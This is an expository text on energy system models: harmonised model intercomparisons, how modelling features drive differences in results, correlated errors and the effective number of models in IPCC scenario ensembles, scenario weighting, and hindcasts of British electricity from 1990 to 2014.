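*Simulation Demonstrating a 100% Stable Grid With 100% Wind, Water, and Solar* (Jacobson, 2017) reports a rerun of the model without additional hydropower turbines, in which supply still met demand over five years. This is the right kind of test because it checks whether the conclusion depends on the disputed input. But the rerun also changed the region, covering the United States and Canada together. Separating the two effects would also require a run for the United States alone without the additional turbines.

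The disputed model, LOADMATCH, is a simulation that moves through the years in 30-second steps and checks whether a given set of plants and storage can meet demand. It does not search for the cheapest set. It treats the whole country as a single point, so it cannot test whether power lines could carry the electricity to where people need it. Even a flawless run would show only that supply and demand can balance in one particular system at an estimated cost. An optimisation result that included some nuclear power would not contradict that finding, because the 2015 study excluded nuclear power, bioenergy and CCS from the start and did not test whether they would make the system cheaper.

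## Running several models on the same inputs

Studies that use their own inputs can reach very different results. *Materealistic?* (2026) extracted results from 59 studies of a highly decarbonised Europe, in which added solar capacity ranges from 0.12 to 5.1 TW. Differences in scope explain part of that range. Only four of the 29 studies with the most new capacity overall cover electricity alone, compared with 21 of the 30 with the least. The rest of the range could come from differences in costs, demand or equations, or from mistakes.

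A harmonised comparison gives several models the same inputs and scenario definitions. Any remaining difference in their results must then come from the models' equations, the settings that modellers chose, or an error.

Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2025), in *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models*, compared four models of the US electricity system: GenX, Switch, Temoa and USENSYS. They built a shared dataset, ran a simple base case and corrected errors until no large unexplained differences remained. Then they changed the models' settings and tested the resulting plans in a single operating model.

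### Building the shared dataset

It is difficult to give several models the same inputs because they need different data. *Data harmonisation for energy system analysis* (Gardian, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in MODEX, a group of six German projects with 40 models. The models' inputs and outputs fell into more than 150 categories. Only a few inputs were common enough to harmonise across all six projects, mainly fuel and CO2 prices, emission factors, demand profiles and the capacity of cross-border power lines. Some data, such as power plant capacity, were an input to one model and an output of another.

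The same number can also mean different things in different models. In some, the interest rate represents the preferences of a particular group of investors, and in others it is the discount rate for a whole economy. One transport model may need the kilometres people travel and another the number of cars, and neither can be converted directly into the other. The modellers in MODEX could not rule out errors in transferring the data. Gardian and colleagues therefore recommend that teams return the inputs they actually used along with their first results.

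The American teams had an easier task because all four models cover electricity in the same country. A program called PowerGenome prepared the data on existing plants, weather, demand and costs. Each model had 26 zones, ten technologies it could build and six investment periods up to 2050. Some models took the full construction cost of a plant as input and others took the yearly payment, so the teams still had to check that the two were equivalent.

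Schivley and colleagues also kept scenarios separate from settings. A scenario is an assumption about the world, such as a limit on emissions, while a setting is a choice about how the model represents it, such as the number of weeks modelled. Teams in other comparisons have often chosen their own settings, and readers have then mistaken the effects of those settings for differences between the models.

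### Tracing a difference to its cause

The base case should be simple enough for modellers to find out why results differ. Henry, Eshraghi and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting reproducibility and increased collaboration in electric sector capacity expansion models*, reduced four US models to a single location and a single year, with no existing plants and no power lines. They chose the costs in one test so that gas, nuclear, wind, solar and batteries were all competitive. The models had identical data, but their total costs still differed by 13 per cent. The teams removed the differences in three rounds:

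| Round | What differed | What the teams agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model did not let nuclear plants vary their output during the day | Nuclear output can follow demand |
| 2 | Batteries began and ended the year at different charge levels, and models counted energy losses at different points | Equal charge at the start and end, with losses counted on charging |
| 3 | One model discounted costs differently within the year, which made its total about 7% lower | Discounting at the end of the year |

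In the first runs, one of the four models built no wind turbines or batteries. By the end, all four built about 247 GW of solar, 47 GW of wind and at least 350 GW of nuclear, and their costs were within 0.3 per cent of each other.

The teams also tested technologies one at a time, which makes faults easier to locate. However, two models can build the same capacity and still work differently. When only nuclear was available, all four models built 717 GW, because that was the year's peak demand. One of them treated reactors as inflexible, which was visible in the hourly output but not in the capacity figures.

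Even rounding the costs could change the results. One of the models built 350 GW of nuclear with costs at full precision but none with the same costs rounded to two decimal places, and the total cost rose by 4 per cent. Rounding turns a cost of 0.0075 dollars per kWh, for instance, into 0.01, which is a third higher. Henry and colleagues had deliberately set the costs close to the point where the cheapest mix changes, so rounding would usually matter less.

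Schivley and colleagues traced most of the early differences between the models to errors in the data, unintended settings, and small differences in when plants could open or close. For example, some models used different costs of capital for plants and power lines, or reduced plants' capacity to allow for breakdowns. The hardest part was telling whether a difference came from a misread input or from the model itself. The teams write that they would have concentrated more on the data files if they had known how closely the models would agree.

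### Testing the plans in one operating model

The models calculate and report costs in different ways, so their totals are hard to compare. Schivley and colleagues therefore entered the plants and power lines from each plan into GenX as fixed inputs and calculated the cost of running them through all 52 weeks of a weather year. The calculation limited how quickly plants could start or change their output, and added $5,000 to the cost for every MWh of unmet demand.

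The charge for unmet demand raises the cost of plans that look cheap because they lack back-up. Suppose a plan saves 100 million dollars a year on gas turbines but leaves 50,000 MWh of demand unmet. The charge for that shortage is 250 million dollars, so in the test the plan costs 150 million dollars more than one that includes the turbines.

With the base settings, the costs of the four models' plans differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, both under current policies and in a scenario with an emissions cap that fell to zero by 2050. The results were this close partly because the teams had kept making corrections until they agreed. The comparison shows that the four models can solve the same problem equally well, but separate teams working from the same data would probably get results that differed more.

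Changes to the net-zero scenario also had similar effects across the models. Without new power lines between regions, annual cost in 2050 rose by 4.6 per cent and emissions by 55 per cent. Without carbon capture, about 300 GW of wind, 250 GW of solar, 150 GW of batteries and 100 GW of ordinary gas plants replaced 300 GW of gas plants with CCS, and emissions in 2050 more than doubled.

Emissions could rise because the model allowed them to exceed the cap at a price of 200 dollars per tonne of CO2. Even in the standard net-zero scenario, emissions never fell below 100 million tonnes a year. Changing this price affected emissions more than any other change to the scenario. At 50 dollars, emissions increased after 2030, and at 1,000 dollars they fell steadily.

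### Retirement rules and other settings

The teams then changed the settings while keeping the scenarios the same:

| New setting | Current policies | Net-zero scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Plants close when they lose money instead of at a set age | About 50% of coal capacity closes at once; emissions are lower at first but higher by 2045 | About 85% of coal capacity closes at once; emissions are slightly lower from 2040 |
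| Limits on starting plants and changing their output | Emissions are 4% higher in 2030 and 10% higher in 2050; less solar, more batteries | Emissions are 8 to 12% lower from 2040; more wind and batteries, less solar and CCS |
| 20 sample weeks instead of 52 | Less wind, more solar, and generally higher emissions | Less wind and more CCS in most models; emissions change by less than 5% |
| Perfect foresight, with 20 weeks | Wind and solar grow fastest around 2040, before subsidies end | Small changes that differ between models |

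The retirement rule had the largest effect. Under age-based retirement, a plant stays in the system until it reaches a standard age, and its upkeep adds to the system's cost even if it hardly runs. Under economic retirement, the model closes a plant once its income no longer covers fuel and upkeep. The original construction cost doesn't count, because closing the plant would not recover it. A coal plant that earns 30 million dollars a year after fuel costs but needs 40 million for upkeep closes immediately, while an old plant that still covers its costs can keep running.

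Under current policies, economic retirement first lowers emissions and later raises them. It lowers them at first because coal plants generate about 500 TWh less in 2027, and gas and wind replace most of that generation. It raises them later because nuclear subsidies expire around 2040 and about 40 per cent of nuclear capacity closes, while some coal plants that would have reached their age limit stay open.

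The remaining coal capacity depends heavily on the coal price. Raising the price by 0.50 dollars per million British thermal units, or about 1.70 dollars per MWh of heat, closed all but 10 GW. A model that retires plants by age fixes their closing dates in advance, so varying the coal price in it could not have revealed this effect. A model's structure can therefore determine which inputs seem to matter.

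Unit commitment, the decision about which plants to switch on and when, has to account for limits on starting plants and changing their output. Large plants need time to start and cannot run below a certain output. Including these limits raised emissions under current policies but lowered them in the net-zero scenario, so an analyst can't correct a model that omits them by adding a fixed percentage. Both economic retirement and unit commitment helped the models find cheaper plans.

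Using 20 sample weeks of weather data instead of 52 raised the cost of the plans by about 3 per cent. The teams needed the smaller sample for perfect foresight because solving all six investment periods together with 52 weeks would have taken too much computer memory. Perfect foresight recovered a little of the extra cost, but the plans were generally no better than those from myopic models with all 52 weeks.

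Foresight also revealed a difference in how the models handled subsidies, despite their shared data. Temoa and USENSYS could apply a wind or solar subsidy for exactly the first ten years of each plant's life. GenX and Switch did not track the age of new plants, so the teams had to convert the subsidy into a one-off payment towards construction. This may partly explain why GenX built more wind and solar than Temoa in the early years.

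Across all models and settings, costs within each scenario were generally within about 10 per cent of each other. Technologies and emissions often varied much more, as they do among near-optimal solutions. A comparison of models run on the same inputs therefore needs to report capacities and emissions as well as costs.

### Which features caused which differences

Two earlier European experiments from the MODEX group examined other features. *Comparison of power sector models by analyzing the impact of modeling features* (van Ouwerkerk, Gils and colleagues, 2021) tested six models on four simple problems, each with only a few technologies to expand. *Model-related outcome differences in power system models with sector coupling* (Gils, Gardian and colleagues, 2022) compared eight models in 16 cases. All the models had the same technologies in only half of those cases.

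*Which model features matter?*, the experiment on foresight and sampled hours described earlier, first gave five European models the same data but let each team keep its usual settings. Onshore wind supplied between 31 and 57 per cent of electricity in 2050, depending on the model. One model stopped using coal in 2040, while another still used it in 2050. Because the results still differed this much with shared data, the teams aligned the settings and varied one feature at a time.

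| Feature | Effect on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for plant outages | About 10% more gas capacity | van Ouwerkerk and colleagues |
| Fixed ratio between a store's size and its power | Almost only batteries, hardly any hydrogen storage | van Ouwerkerk and colleagues |
| Fixed order for using plants, with no foresight | No batteries and more nuclear when these were the only two options | van Ouwerkerk and colleagues |
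| Physical power flows instead of simple transfer limits | More new power lines | van Ouwerkerk and colleagues |
| Different technologies in each model | Use of some technologies differs by more than a factor of ten | Gils and colleagues |
| Simulation instead of optimisation | Costs 50% higher in 2050, with earlier CCS and later use of coal | *Which model features matter?* |
| 12 large regions instead of 28 countries | More onshore wind until 2035 or 2040, then less | *Which model features matter?* |

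The storage result shows that a seemingly minor rule can change the whole mix. One model required hydrogen caverns to hold enough energy for 400 hours at full charging power, while caverns in the other models never exceeded 197 hours. The rule made hydrogen storage more expensive, so that model's solution used batteries instead.

Combining countries into larger regions makes wind look easier to use because the model then ignores transmission limits between those countries. It can, for example, send unlimited wind power from one end of Scandinavia to the other. The resulting differences in generation for 2035 reached 370 TWh, or about 7 per cent of demand.

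The simulation model, HECTOR, divided investment among all the technologies it projected to be profitable, and it overestimated how often some of them would run. A higher carbon price left its energy mix unchanged. *Which model features matter?* attributes this to the many parameters that HECTOR's users set by hand. The experiment included only one simulation model, so the result is weak evidence about simulation in general.

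The choice of technologies had the largest effect of these features. When all eight models in Gils and colleagues had the same technologies, most differed by less than 20 per cent on measures such as costs and the use of gas turbines. The main outliers were the model with physical power flows and the one with a fixed order for using plants. The gaps were much larger in the other cases because no two models covered the same technologies, even though they still shared their data. Some of those gaps were only differences in counting. Models without district heating, for instance, gave lower costs partly because they left out the fuel for that heat.

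A few results hardly depended on the model. Every model kept some power plants that could run whenever needed, even when wind and solar could in theory have generated more than the whole year's demand. Battery use, by contrast, varied widely because electric cars and heat pumps replaced batteries in some models.

It is hard to know whether these effects would be as large in full national models. Van Ouwerkerk and colleagues expect them to be less visible there, because a model with more technologies has more ways to compensate for an awkward rule. Henry and colleagues warn that complex models may contain many more hidden differences. The American comparison supports the more optimistic view for cost, but only after a lot of work to align the models.

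### What shared inputs cannot test

A harmonised comparison tests whether the models calculate correctly from their inputs, but not whether those inputs will prove right. If every model receives the same wrong figure, they will all be wrong, and adding another model with the same input would not correct the error.

In the American comparison, all four models used the wrong emission cap for 2027. The teams had mistakenly taken their figure, 847 million tonnes of CO2, from the 2025 results of an earlier study. The correct figure was 494 million. Because all the models used the same wrong cap, comparing their results could not have revealed the error, and someone had to check the number against its source.

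None of the models included growth in demand from data centres. The emission targets came from a study in which electrolysers make hydrogen, but the models left out the electricity those electrolysers would need. The current-policies scenario assumed that new wind and solar plants would receive subsidies until 2040, but Congress cut most of those subsidies short in July 2025. Because the models shared these omissions and assumptions, the spread of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent between them can't be used to estimate how far the real cost of American electricity will be from their figures.

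### Does harmonising hide real disagreement?

Modellers often have good reasons for choosing different inputs and equations. If one team expects solar to cost 60 euros per MWh and another expects 63, the gap helps show how uncertain the cost is, and giving both teams the same figure removes that information. Henry and colleagues accept this and argue that well-documented differences between results can be valuable because they reflect real differences of opinion.

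Harmonising the equations can also make models less realistic. The model with inflexible reactors had that rule because many nuclear plants run at steady output. The teams dropped it to make the models comparable, and Henry and colleagues stress that they are not recommending the simpler version. In MODEX, reducing the models to what they had in common left some projects with scenarios that were no longer very plausible.

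The best reply is to publish both kinds of run. Fejzic and colleagues describe their comparison of Nordic models, which kept each team's inputs, as a complement to harmonised studies. Together, the two kinds of run show whether results differ because of the inputs or the models. If both teams' models choose solar when it costs 60 euros and nuclear when solar costs 63, as in the small example, the teams disagree only about the cost of solar, and they can look for better evidence on that. If one model still chooses nuclear when solar costs 60, the cause is in its equations or settings.

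Schivley and colleagues also avoided some of the loss of detail by adding features to the models. By the end, most or all of the four could handle economic retirement and both myopic and perfect foresight, which some initially could not. The teams could then switch each feature on and measure its effect. This takes a lot of computing, and they ran only some of the possible combinations of scenarios and settings.

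## What agreement between models proves

All four models in the American comparison used the same wrong emission cap, so comparing their results could not reveal the mistake. Models from separate studies share fewer inputs, and teams have now published enough scenarios to measure how closely the results agree. Whether that agreement is good evidence depends on how likely the models are to share errors.

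### What the IPCC's scenarios agree on

For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collected scenarios from modelling teams around the world. A team led by Mark Dekker at PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, analysed 1,202 of them in 2023. PBL's *The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes* explains that the team asked whether results differed because of the climate target, the model, or other assumptions such as economic growth. The team used Sobol indices to divide the variance of each result among these three causes.

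An invented example shows how this works. Two models each calculate the share of renewables and of solar in electricity, once with a loose climate target and once with a strict one:

| Share of electricity (%) | Model A, loose | Model A, strict | Model B, loose | Model B, strict | Variance due to target | Variance due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All renewables | 40 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 94% | 6% |
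| Solar only | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 10% | 90% |

The strict target adds 40 percentage points of renewables in both models, while the models differ by only 10 points, so the total depends mostly on the target. The amount of solar depends mostly on the model. The stricter target adds only 10 points of solar in both models, while the models differ by 30 points because model A relies more on wind. The models still agree that a stricter target increases solar.

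The IPCC scenarios show a similar pattern. The use of fossil fuels without carbon capture and storage (CCS) depends mainly on the climate target, and so does the total amount of renewable electricity up to 2050. The amounts of individual technologies depend mostly on the model, including nuclear, hydropower and biomass by 2030 and solar after that, although wind power in 2030 still depends mainly on the target. The model also accounts for about 60 per cent of the spread in electricity use by industry, transport and buildings. This figure falls to about 40 per cent when electricity is measured as a share of each sector's energy, because part of the disagreement is about total energy use.

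Models agree on fossil fuels partly because a tight emission limit leaves few options. Burning coal releases CO2, so the modelled energy system has to burn less coal, capture the CO2 or remove an equal amount from the air. The agreement is still informative, because removal could have offset continued coal use, yet practically all scenarios that keep warming below 2 °C phase out coal burned without CCS.

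A result may not be in doubt even if most of its variation comes from differences between models. Late in the century, most scenarios have a high share of renewables whatever the climate target, so the remaining variation comes mainly from the models. Hydropower is already close to its maximum potential in scenarios with little climate policy, so a stricter target changes it little.

### A more balanced set of scenarios

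Assumptions about population, growth and lifestyles explained little of the variance in most results. PBL says this is probably because most of the scenarios minimised cost and used similar middle-of-the-road assumptions, which varied too little to explain much of the variance.

Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green (2024), in *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model?*, analysed an older collection that avoids much of this problem. It contains 126 runs by six models, spread fairly evenly over five background scenarios with different population and economic growth. In the IPCC collection, more than 90 per cent of the runs share a single background. Al Khourdajie and colleagues fitted a regression to each result and used Shapley values to divide the explained variance among the target, the background and the model.

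| Result | Main causes of variance in the IPCC collection | Main causes in the more balanced collection |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels without CCS | Target | Target |
| Total renewables | Target up to 2050, then model | Target, with a growing role for the model |
| Wind and solar separately | Mostly model | Mostly model |
| Total final energy | Target accounts for 49% in 2050 | Background by 2100, followed by target |
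| Coal and gas with CCS | Mostly model | Background, with a large unexplained part |

The two analyses agree about fossil fuels, total renewables, and wind and solar. When the scenarios' background assumptions vary more, however, population and economic growth become the main reason total energy use differs by the end of the century. The small role of these two factors in the IPCC collection therefore reflects which scenarios teams submitted more than what drives energy use.

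The analyses differ on CCS partly because of their methods. Some models use a lot of CCS only when the target is strict or energy demand is high. The PBL team included interactions between target and model in the effects of those two factors, while the regression left them unexplained. Al Khourdajie and colleagues consider guidance on fossil fuels with CCS and on hydrogen the least robust, because a few unusual combinations of model, target and background strongly affect the results.

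### Model fingerprints

If the choice of model matters this much, readers need to know how a particular model tends to behave. In *Identifying energy model fingerprints in mitigation scenarios*, Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues (2023) ran eight models through the same ten scenarios for Europe. One scenario continued current policies. The other nine added a carbon price that rose to 580 dollars per tonne in 2050, and most also changed another assumption, such as the amount of bioenergy available.

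The team then calculated 24 indicators for each model, such as how far the carbon price cut emissions and how much hydrogen the model used. A model's "fingerprint" shows how far its results lie above or below the median of all the runs, measured in standard deviations. REMIND and TIAM-ECN, two global models, have almost opposite fingerprints:

| Indicator | REMIND | TIAM-ECN |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cut in response to the carbon price | +1.8 | −1.6 |
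| Largest difference in energy supply | Renewables, +0.7 | Fossil fuels, +1.4 |
| Electrification | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.6 | +2.8 |

REMIND projects that a carbon price will replace fossil fuels with renewables and electrify transport and buildings. At the same price, TIAM-ECN projects more fossil fuel use and smaller, more expensive emissions cuts. A government that used only REMIND would probably view carbon pricing much more favourably than one that used only TIAM-ECN.

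Model type does not explain these differences. REMIND, WITCH and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM all represent the whole economy and optimise over the full period, but their responses to the carbon price are +1.8, −0.4 and −0.5. Eight models are too few to rule out a link between type and response, but choosing models of different types does not guarantee a representative range of results.

The models' responses differ partly because the indicator compares emissions with each model's own current-policies scenario. In that scenario, emissions fall by 74 per cent in REMIND but rise by 33 per cent in MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, partly because MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM covers a different region. Fingerprints also compare models only with each other, so an error shared by all eight would hardly show up. Dekker and colleagues warn against treating the median as the most appropriate result.

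Knowing a model's fingerprint is especially useful when only one model covers each climate target. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* describes a new set of scenarios for climate modellers where this is the case. The "very low" emission scenario comes from REMIND-MAgPIE, the "low" one from MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and the "medium" one from IMAGE. If the "very low" scenario has more solar power than the "low" one, the reason may be the stricter target, the different model, or both.

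### The effective number of models

Agreement between models can mislead in two ways, according to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists. If two models are really the same, the second adds no information. If they are separate but share a false assumption, they may agree because of it. In both cases, the models' errors are correlated.

Suppose that each of $n$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

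$$
\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]
$$

An average of $m$ fully independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}
$$

Eight models with $r=0.5$ count as $8/4.5$, or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is 2.

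The next table applies this to eight models that estimate wind power's share of electricity. Each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. The "apparent error" is the error an analyst would calculate from the spread between the models if they were assumed to be independent.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models | Typical spread between models (points) | Apparent error of the average (points) | Actual error of the average (points) |
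|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 9.1 |

Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging the models reduces the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. The spread between models comes only from the individual parts, so it doesn't measure the shared error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error three times as large as the spread suggests. As the correlation rises, the models agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate.

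We rarely know $r$, because measuring it requires the models' errors, which nobody can calculate for 2050 yet. Models have been wrong in the same direction before, as when all nine teams in Way and colleagues' comparison underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. But that shared error is not enough to work out $r$ for a different question, such as how much storage Europe will need.

The formula also assumes that every model is equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that there is one right answer. The last assumption is doubtful for technology mixes, because very different systems can cost almost the same. The formula suits total cost better.

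Even without a value for $r$, readers can ask which assumption might have produced a result and whether every model made it. For example, the lack of new nuclear plants in the Nordic models was weak evidence because several teams had prohibited them. If a model allowed new plants at a realistic cost and its results still included none, that would be much better evidence.

### Where shared errors come from

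Climate researchers have studied this problem longer than energy modellers have. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that research groups share literature, ideas, data for testing models and even sections of code. Models with different names may therefore have similar biases. Energy models also have much in common with each other.

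Most of the scenarios in a large collection may come from only a few models. Two models supplied 49 per cent of the scenarios in the IPCC database. According to CICERO, teams submitted results from more than 50 models, but four models supplied two-thirds of the scenarios, and about half of all the scenarios came from one study. Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters found in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025) that the model with the most scenarios considerably influenced several key IPCC findings, including how far emissions fall by 2030.

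Models are also often similar because they use the same software. Of the 308 studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues reviewed, 34 per cent used TIMES or its predecessor MARKAL, and another 14 per cent used OSeMOSYS or a framework built on its code. Two teams that use TIMES share many of its equations but can enter completely different costs and demand, so their models are more likely to share structural errors than input errors.

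Models built with different software can still share assumptions and data. The review found 63 named frameworks, and rarely used ones have become more common in recent years. But 67 per cent of the studies used purely linear equations and most assumed perfect foresight, so many of the frameworks make similar simplifications. Two teams with different software may also take their costs from the same database. The solar figures that one European study took from another show how an old number can pass through several publications and look like a separate estimate each time.

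Checking a model's results against an official scenario can be circular if the model's inputs came from that scenario. In the European comparison by Mikropoulos and colleagues, the EnergyPLAN team based its energy system on European Commission scenarios calculated with another model, PRIMES. Its current-policies scenario for 2050 replicated the Commission's baseline. The study then used the same baseline as a benchmark for the models' current-policies results. For EnergyPLAN, a good match shows that the team copied the scenario correctly, but adds no evidence that the scenario is realistic. The other models' results were not copies, but they were not fully independent either, because the study had matched population and economic growth to a Commission scenario.

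Plausibility checks can also make scenarios more alike. The IAMC, an association of integrated assessment modellers, has a criterion called *Feasibility Concern|Solar PV Capacity* that flags scenarios whose solar growth up to 2030 is inconsistent with a BloombergNEF market outlook. This is a sensible way to catch unrealistic scenarios, because developers can build solar plants quickly and near-term plans are fairly well known. But if modellers adjust their scenarios to pass the check, those scenarios no longer independently support the outlook.

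Modellers also come from a fairly narrow group. Authors at European institutions account for 58 per cent of the authorships in Ruiz Manuel and colleagues' review. Gusheva et al. (2024) found in *Changing role of integrated assessment modeling* that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate research with integrated assessment models. People with similar training and surroundings may overlook the same options, although this does not make their results wrong.

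### Who projects how much solar

Projections of solar power can depend heavily on their source. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, collected 1,550 global scenarios, in which the highest solar capacity for 2050 was roughly a hundred times the lowest. They recorded features such as the type of organisation, the model's scope and the climate policy, then used machine learning to find which features best predicted solar growth.

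IPCC scenarios consistently had less solar power and higher solar costs than the other scenarios. Eker explains in *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty*, a commentary on the study, that the most important features depended on which scenarios the analysis included. Across the full set, climate and technology policies mattered most. Among the 190 scenarios from outside the IPCC reports, which covered a wider range of solar growth, the type of organisation and the model's boundaries mattered most. In an initial analysis, scenarios from renewable energy companies and consultancies had the highest growth.

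The study cannot establish that organisations project whatever suits them. The link between projections and type of organisation did not hold in the final analysis of the full set, in which 88 per cent of the scenarios were IPCC scenarios from a limited range of organisations. A renewable energy company might project more solar because of its commercial interests, or because it has more recent prices. Only 116 of the 1,550 scenarios included cost data, so the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

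A scenario's date also affects how closely it agrees with others. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* compares the scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 and 2022 reports. Among those that limit warming to 1.5 to 2 °C, the newer ones have more electrification and a higher share of wind and solar in electricity. Two scenarios may therefore disagree mainly because one is eight years older, and two recent ones may agree because both teams responded to the same fall in prices. The Scenario Compass Initiative now combines the IPCC's collection with newer studies and still accepts submissions, which should make it easier to compare scenarios of a similar age.

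### Weighting the scenarios

One response to duplicates is to count them less. The IPCC did this informally in its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, when it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emission statistics because their emissions were almost identical. It kept them for other parts of the analysis. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, propose a systematic method. The weight of scenario $i$ is

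$$
w_i=\frac{R_i\,Q_i}{D_i}
$$

Here $R_i$ is the scenario's relevance to the question and $Q_i$ is its quality, both scored from 0 to 1. $D_i$ is at least 1 and increases as more scenarios resemble this one. Suppose four nearly identical scenarios reach net-zero emissions in 2090 and a very different one does so in 2070. The simple average is 2086. If $D_i$ is 4 for each of the similar scenarios and 1 for the other, the weighted average is 2080. The real method measures similarity with up to 15 variables, including emissions, economic output and energy use.

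Beath and colleagues reweighted the IPCC's 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, giving less weight to similar scenarios. This moved the median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. Small changes in weight can move this median a long way because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century, and the unweighted median falls among the last of them to do so. Among the 50 alone, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068, and the median year for net-zero CO2 hardly changed.

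The weights also did little to reduce the dominance of the largest contributors, lowering a standard measure of the collection's concentration by only 6 to 11 per cent. Weighting cannot represent futures that nobody has modelled.

Independent models can produce similar results. If two teams with different equations and data both find 50 per cent wind, their agreement is valuable, but a method that compares only results treats it as duplication. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant. They also warn that the method can give too much weight to scenarios at the edge of what is realistic, and that people could choose weights to support a conclusion they already prefer.

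Beath and colleagues also used a simpler test, leaving out one model or project at a time. If a finding changes when one model is left out, it depends heavily on that model, but a finding that stays the same may still depend on an assumption that all the remaining models share.

### The case for varied models

Under the formula for the effective number of models, four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.5 independent models, while a hundred with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. A team with money for one more study would therefore often learn more from a model with different equations and data than from another version of the same model.

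Variety helps less if it brings in poor models. The average of those four models has a typical error 63 per cent as large as one model's. If each of the four has an error 1.6 times that of a single good model, averaging them is no better than using the good model alone. It therefore makes sense to look for models that are both different and well tested.

Anyone choosing a varied collection must also decide which differences matter. Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, explains that the IPCC accepts scenarios that pass basic checks, without a planned design or a limit on the number from each model. The IPCC thus avoids politically sensitive choices, such as whether to ask for scenarios without economic growth, but its collection depends on what teams happen to submit. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte recommend including more kinds of models and methods, and the PBL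 team wants a wider range of assumptions about growth, lifestyles and technology preferences.

### Why the range is not a probability interval

The IPCC often summarises its scenarios by the range that contains the middle half of them. Al Khourdajie and colleagues report that, in scenarios that limit warming to 2 °C, this range for natural gas use in 2050 runs from 40 per cent below the 2019 level to 10 per cent above it. This does not mean that gas use has a 50 per cent chance of falling within the range, because the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. If one team submitted another hundred scenarios with high gas use, the range would move upwards even though nothing in the real world had changed.

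The range of model results could be too narrow because the models share errors, or because nobody has modelled some of the possibilities. PBL notes that disagreement between models can reflect a lack of knowledge, but can also mean that policymakers can choose between options according to their preferences. A government that could meet its target with either more wind or more gas with CCS does not need a probability for each option, because its own decision will help determine the outcome.

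Planners can still use a range of model results to test their decisions. Someone considering a new gas field, for example, could check whether it would pay for itself if gas use fell by 40 per cent, and then test a larger fall in case the models share an error.

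## Testing models and projections against the past

Comparing models with past events can reveal errors that all the models share, which comparisons between models would miss. Researchers can run a hindcast with the actual costs and demand, so that any remaining error comes mostly from the model itself. They can also compare a projection published years ago with what happened, but then the error may come from the model, its inputs or an unforeseen policy change.

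Suppose a team used the model from the small example in 2010 to project 2025. The team assumed solar with storage would cost 70 euros per MWh, but the actual cost was 60. All the other inputs were right.

| | Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Nuclear (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection from 2010 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Hindcast with the actual solar cost | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| What the region built | 50 | 35 | 15 |

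The projection contained no solar and far too much nuclear. The hindcast instead contained slightly too much solar and too little nuclear, so the wrong cost figure caused the original error. If the team had looked only at the projection, they might have changed the equations to favour solar, which would have made the model worse. The hindcast looks better if we compare costs, because the region's actual mix cost 5,530 million euros, only 2.4 per cent more than the cheapest mix.

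Hindcasts are standard in climate science, where modellers have run every model used for IPCC reports with past data on greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanoes (Glotin, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). Energy modellers adopted the method late. In 2016, Trutnevyte knew of only one earlier study that had rerun an energy model over the past in a way that could explain the model's errors. Glotin, Bourgeois and colleagues later ran a model of French household energy demand from 1984 onwards.

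### British electricity from 1990 to 2014

Trutnevyte's hindcast used D-EXPANSE, a cost-optimising model of the United Kingdom's electricity system with perfect foresight. Demand, fuel prices and construction costs came from historical records. Hardly any records of upkeep costs existed, so those figures came from later studies. Trutnevyte used the same data to calculate the cost of the system that the country actually built, and compared it with the cheapest one:

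| Discount rate | Extra cost of the real path, 1990–2004 | Extra cost, 1990–2014 | Range in 500 random draws, 1990–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

The random draws varied demand, costs and technology data. By 2014, the real path was at least 9 per cent more expensive than the optimum in every draw, so errors in the data are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

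The model also missed much of the "dash for gas" of the early 1990s, when companies built many gas plants within a few years. Its cheapest system had fewer gas plants and more new coal and nuclear plants than were actually built. The model had perfect foresight, so it took account of the rise in gas prices after 2000, which investors could not have known about. Investors and officials also had aims other than low cost. The government was privatising the electricity industry, and the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the dominant generators. Regional suppliers could therefore pass the cost of power from new gas plants on to their customers, despite evidence that it might be more expensive than power from the plants they replaced.

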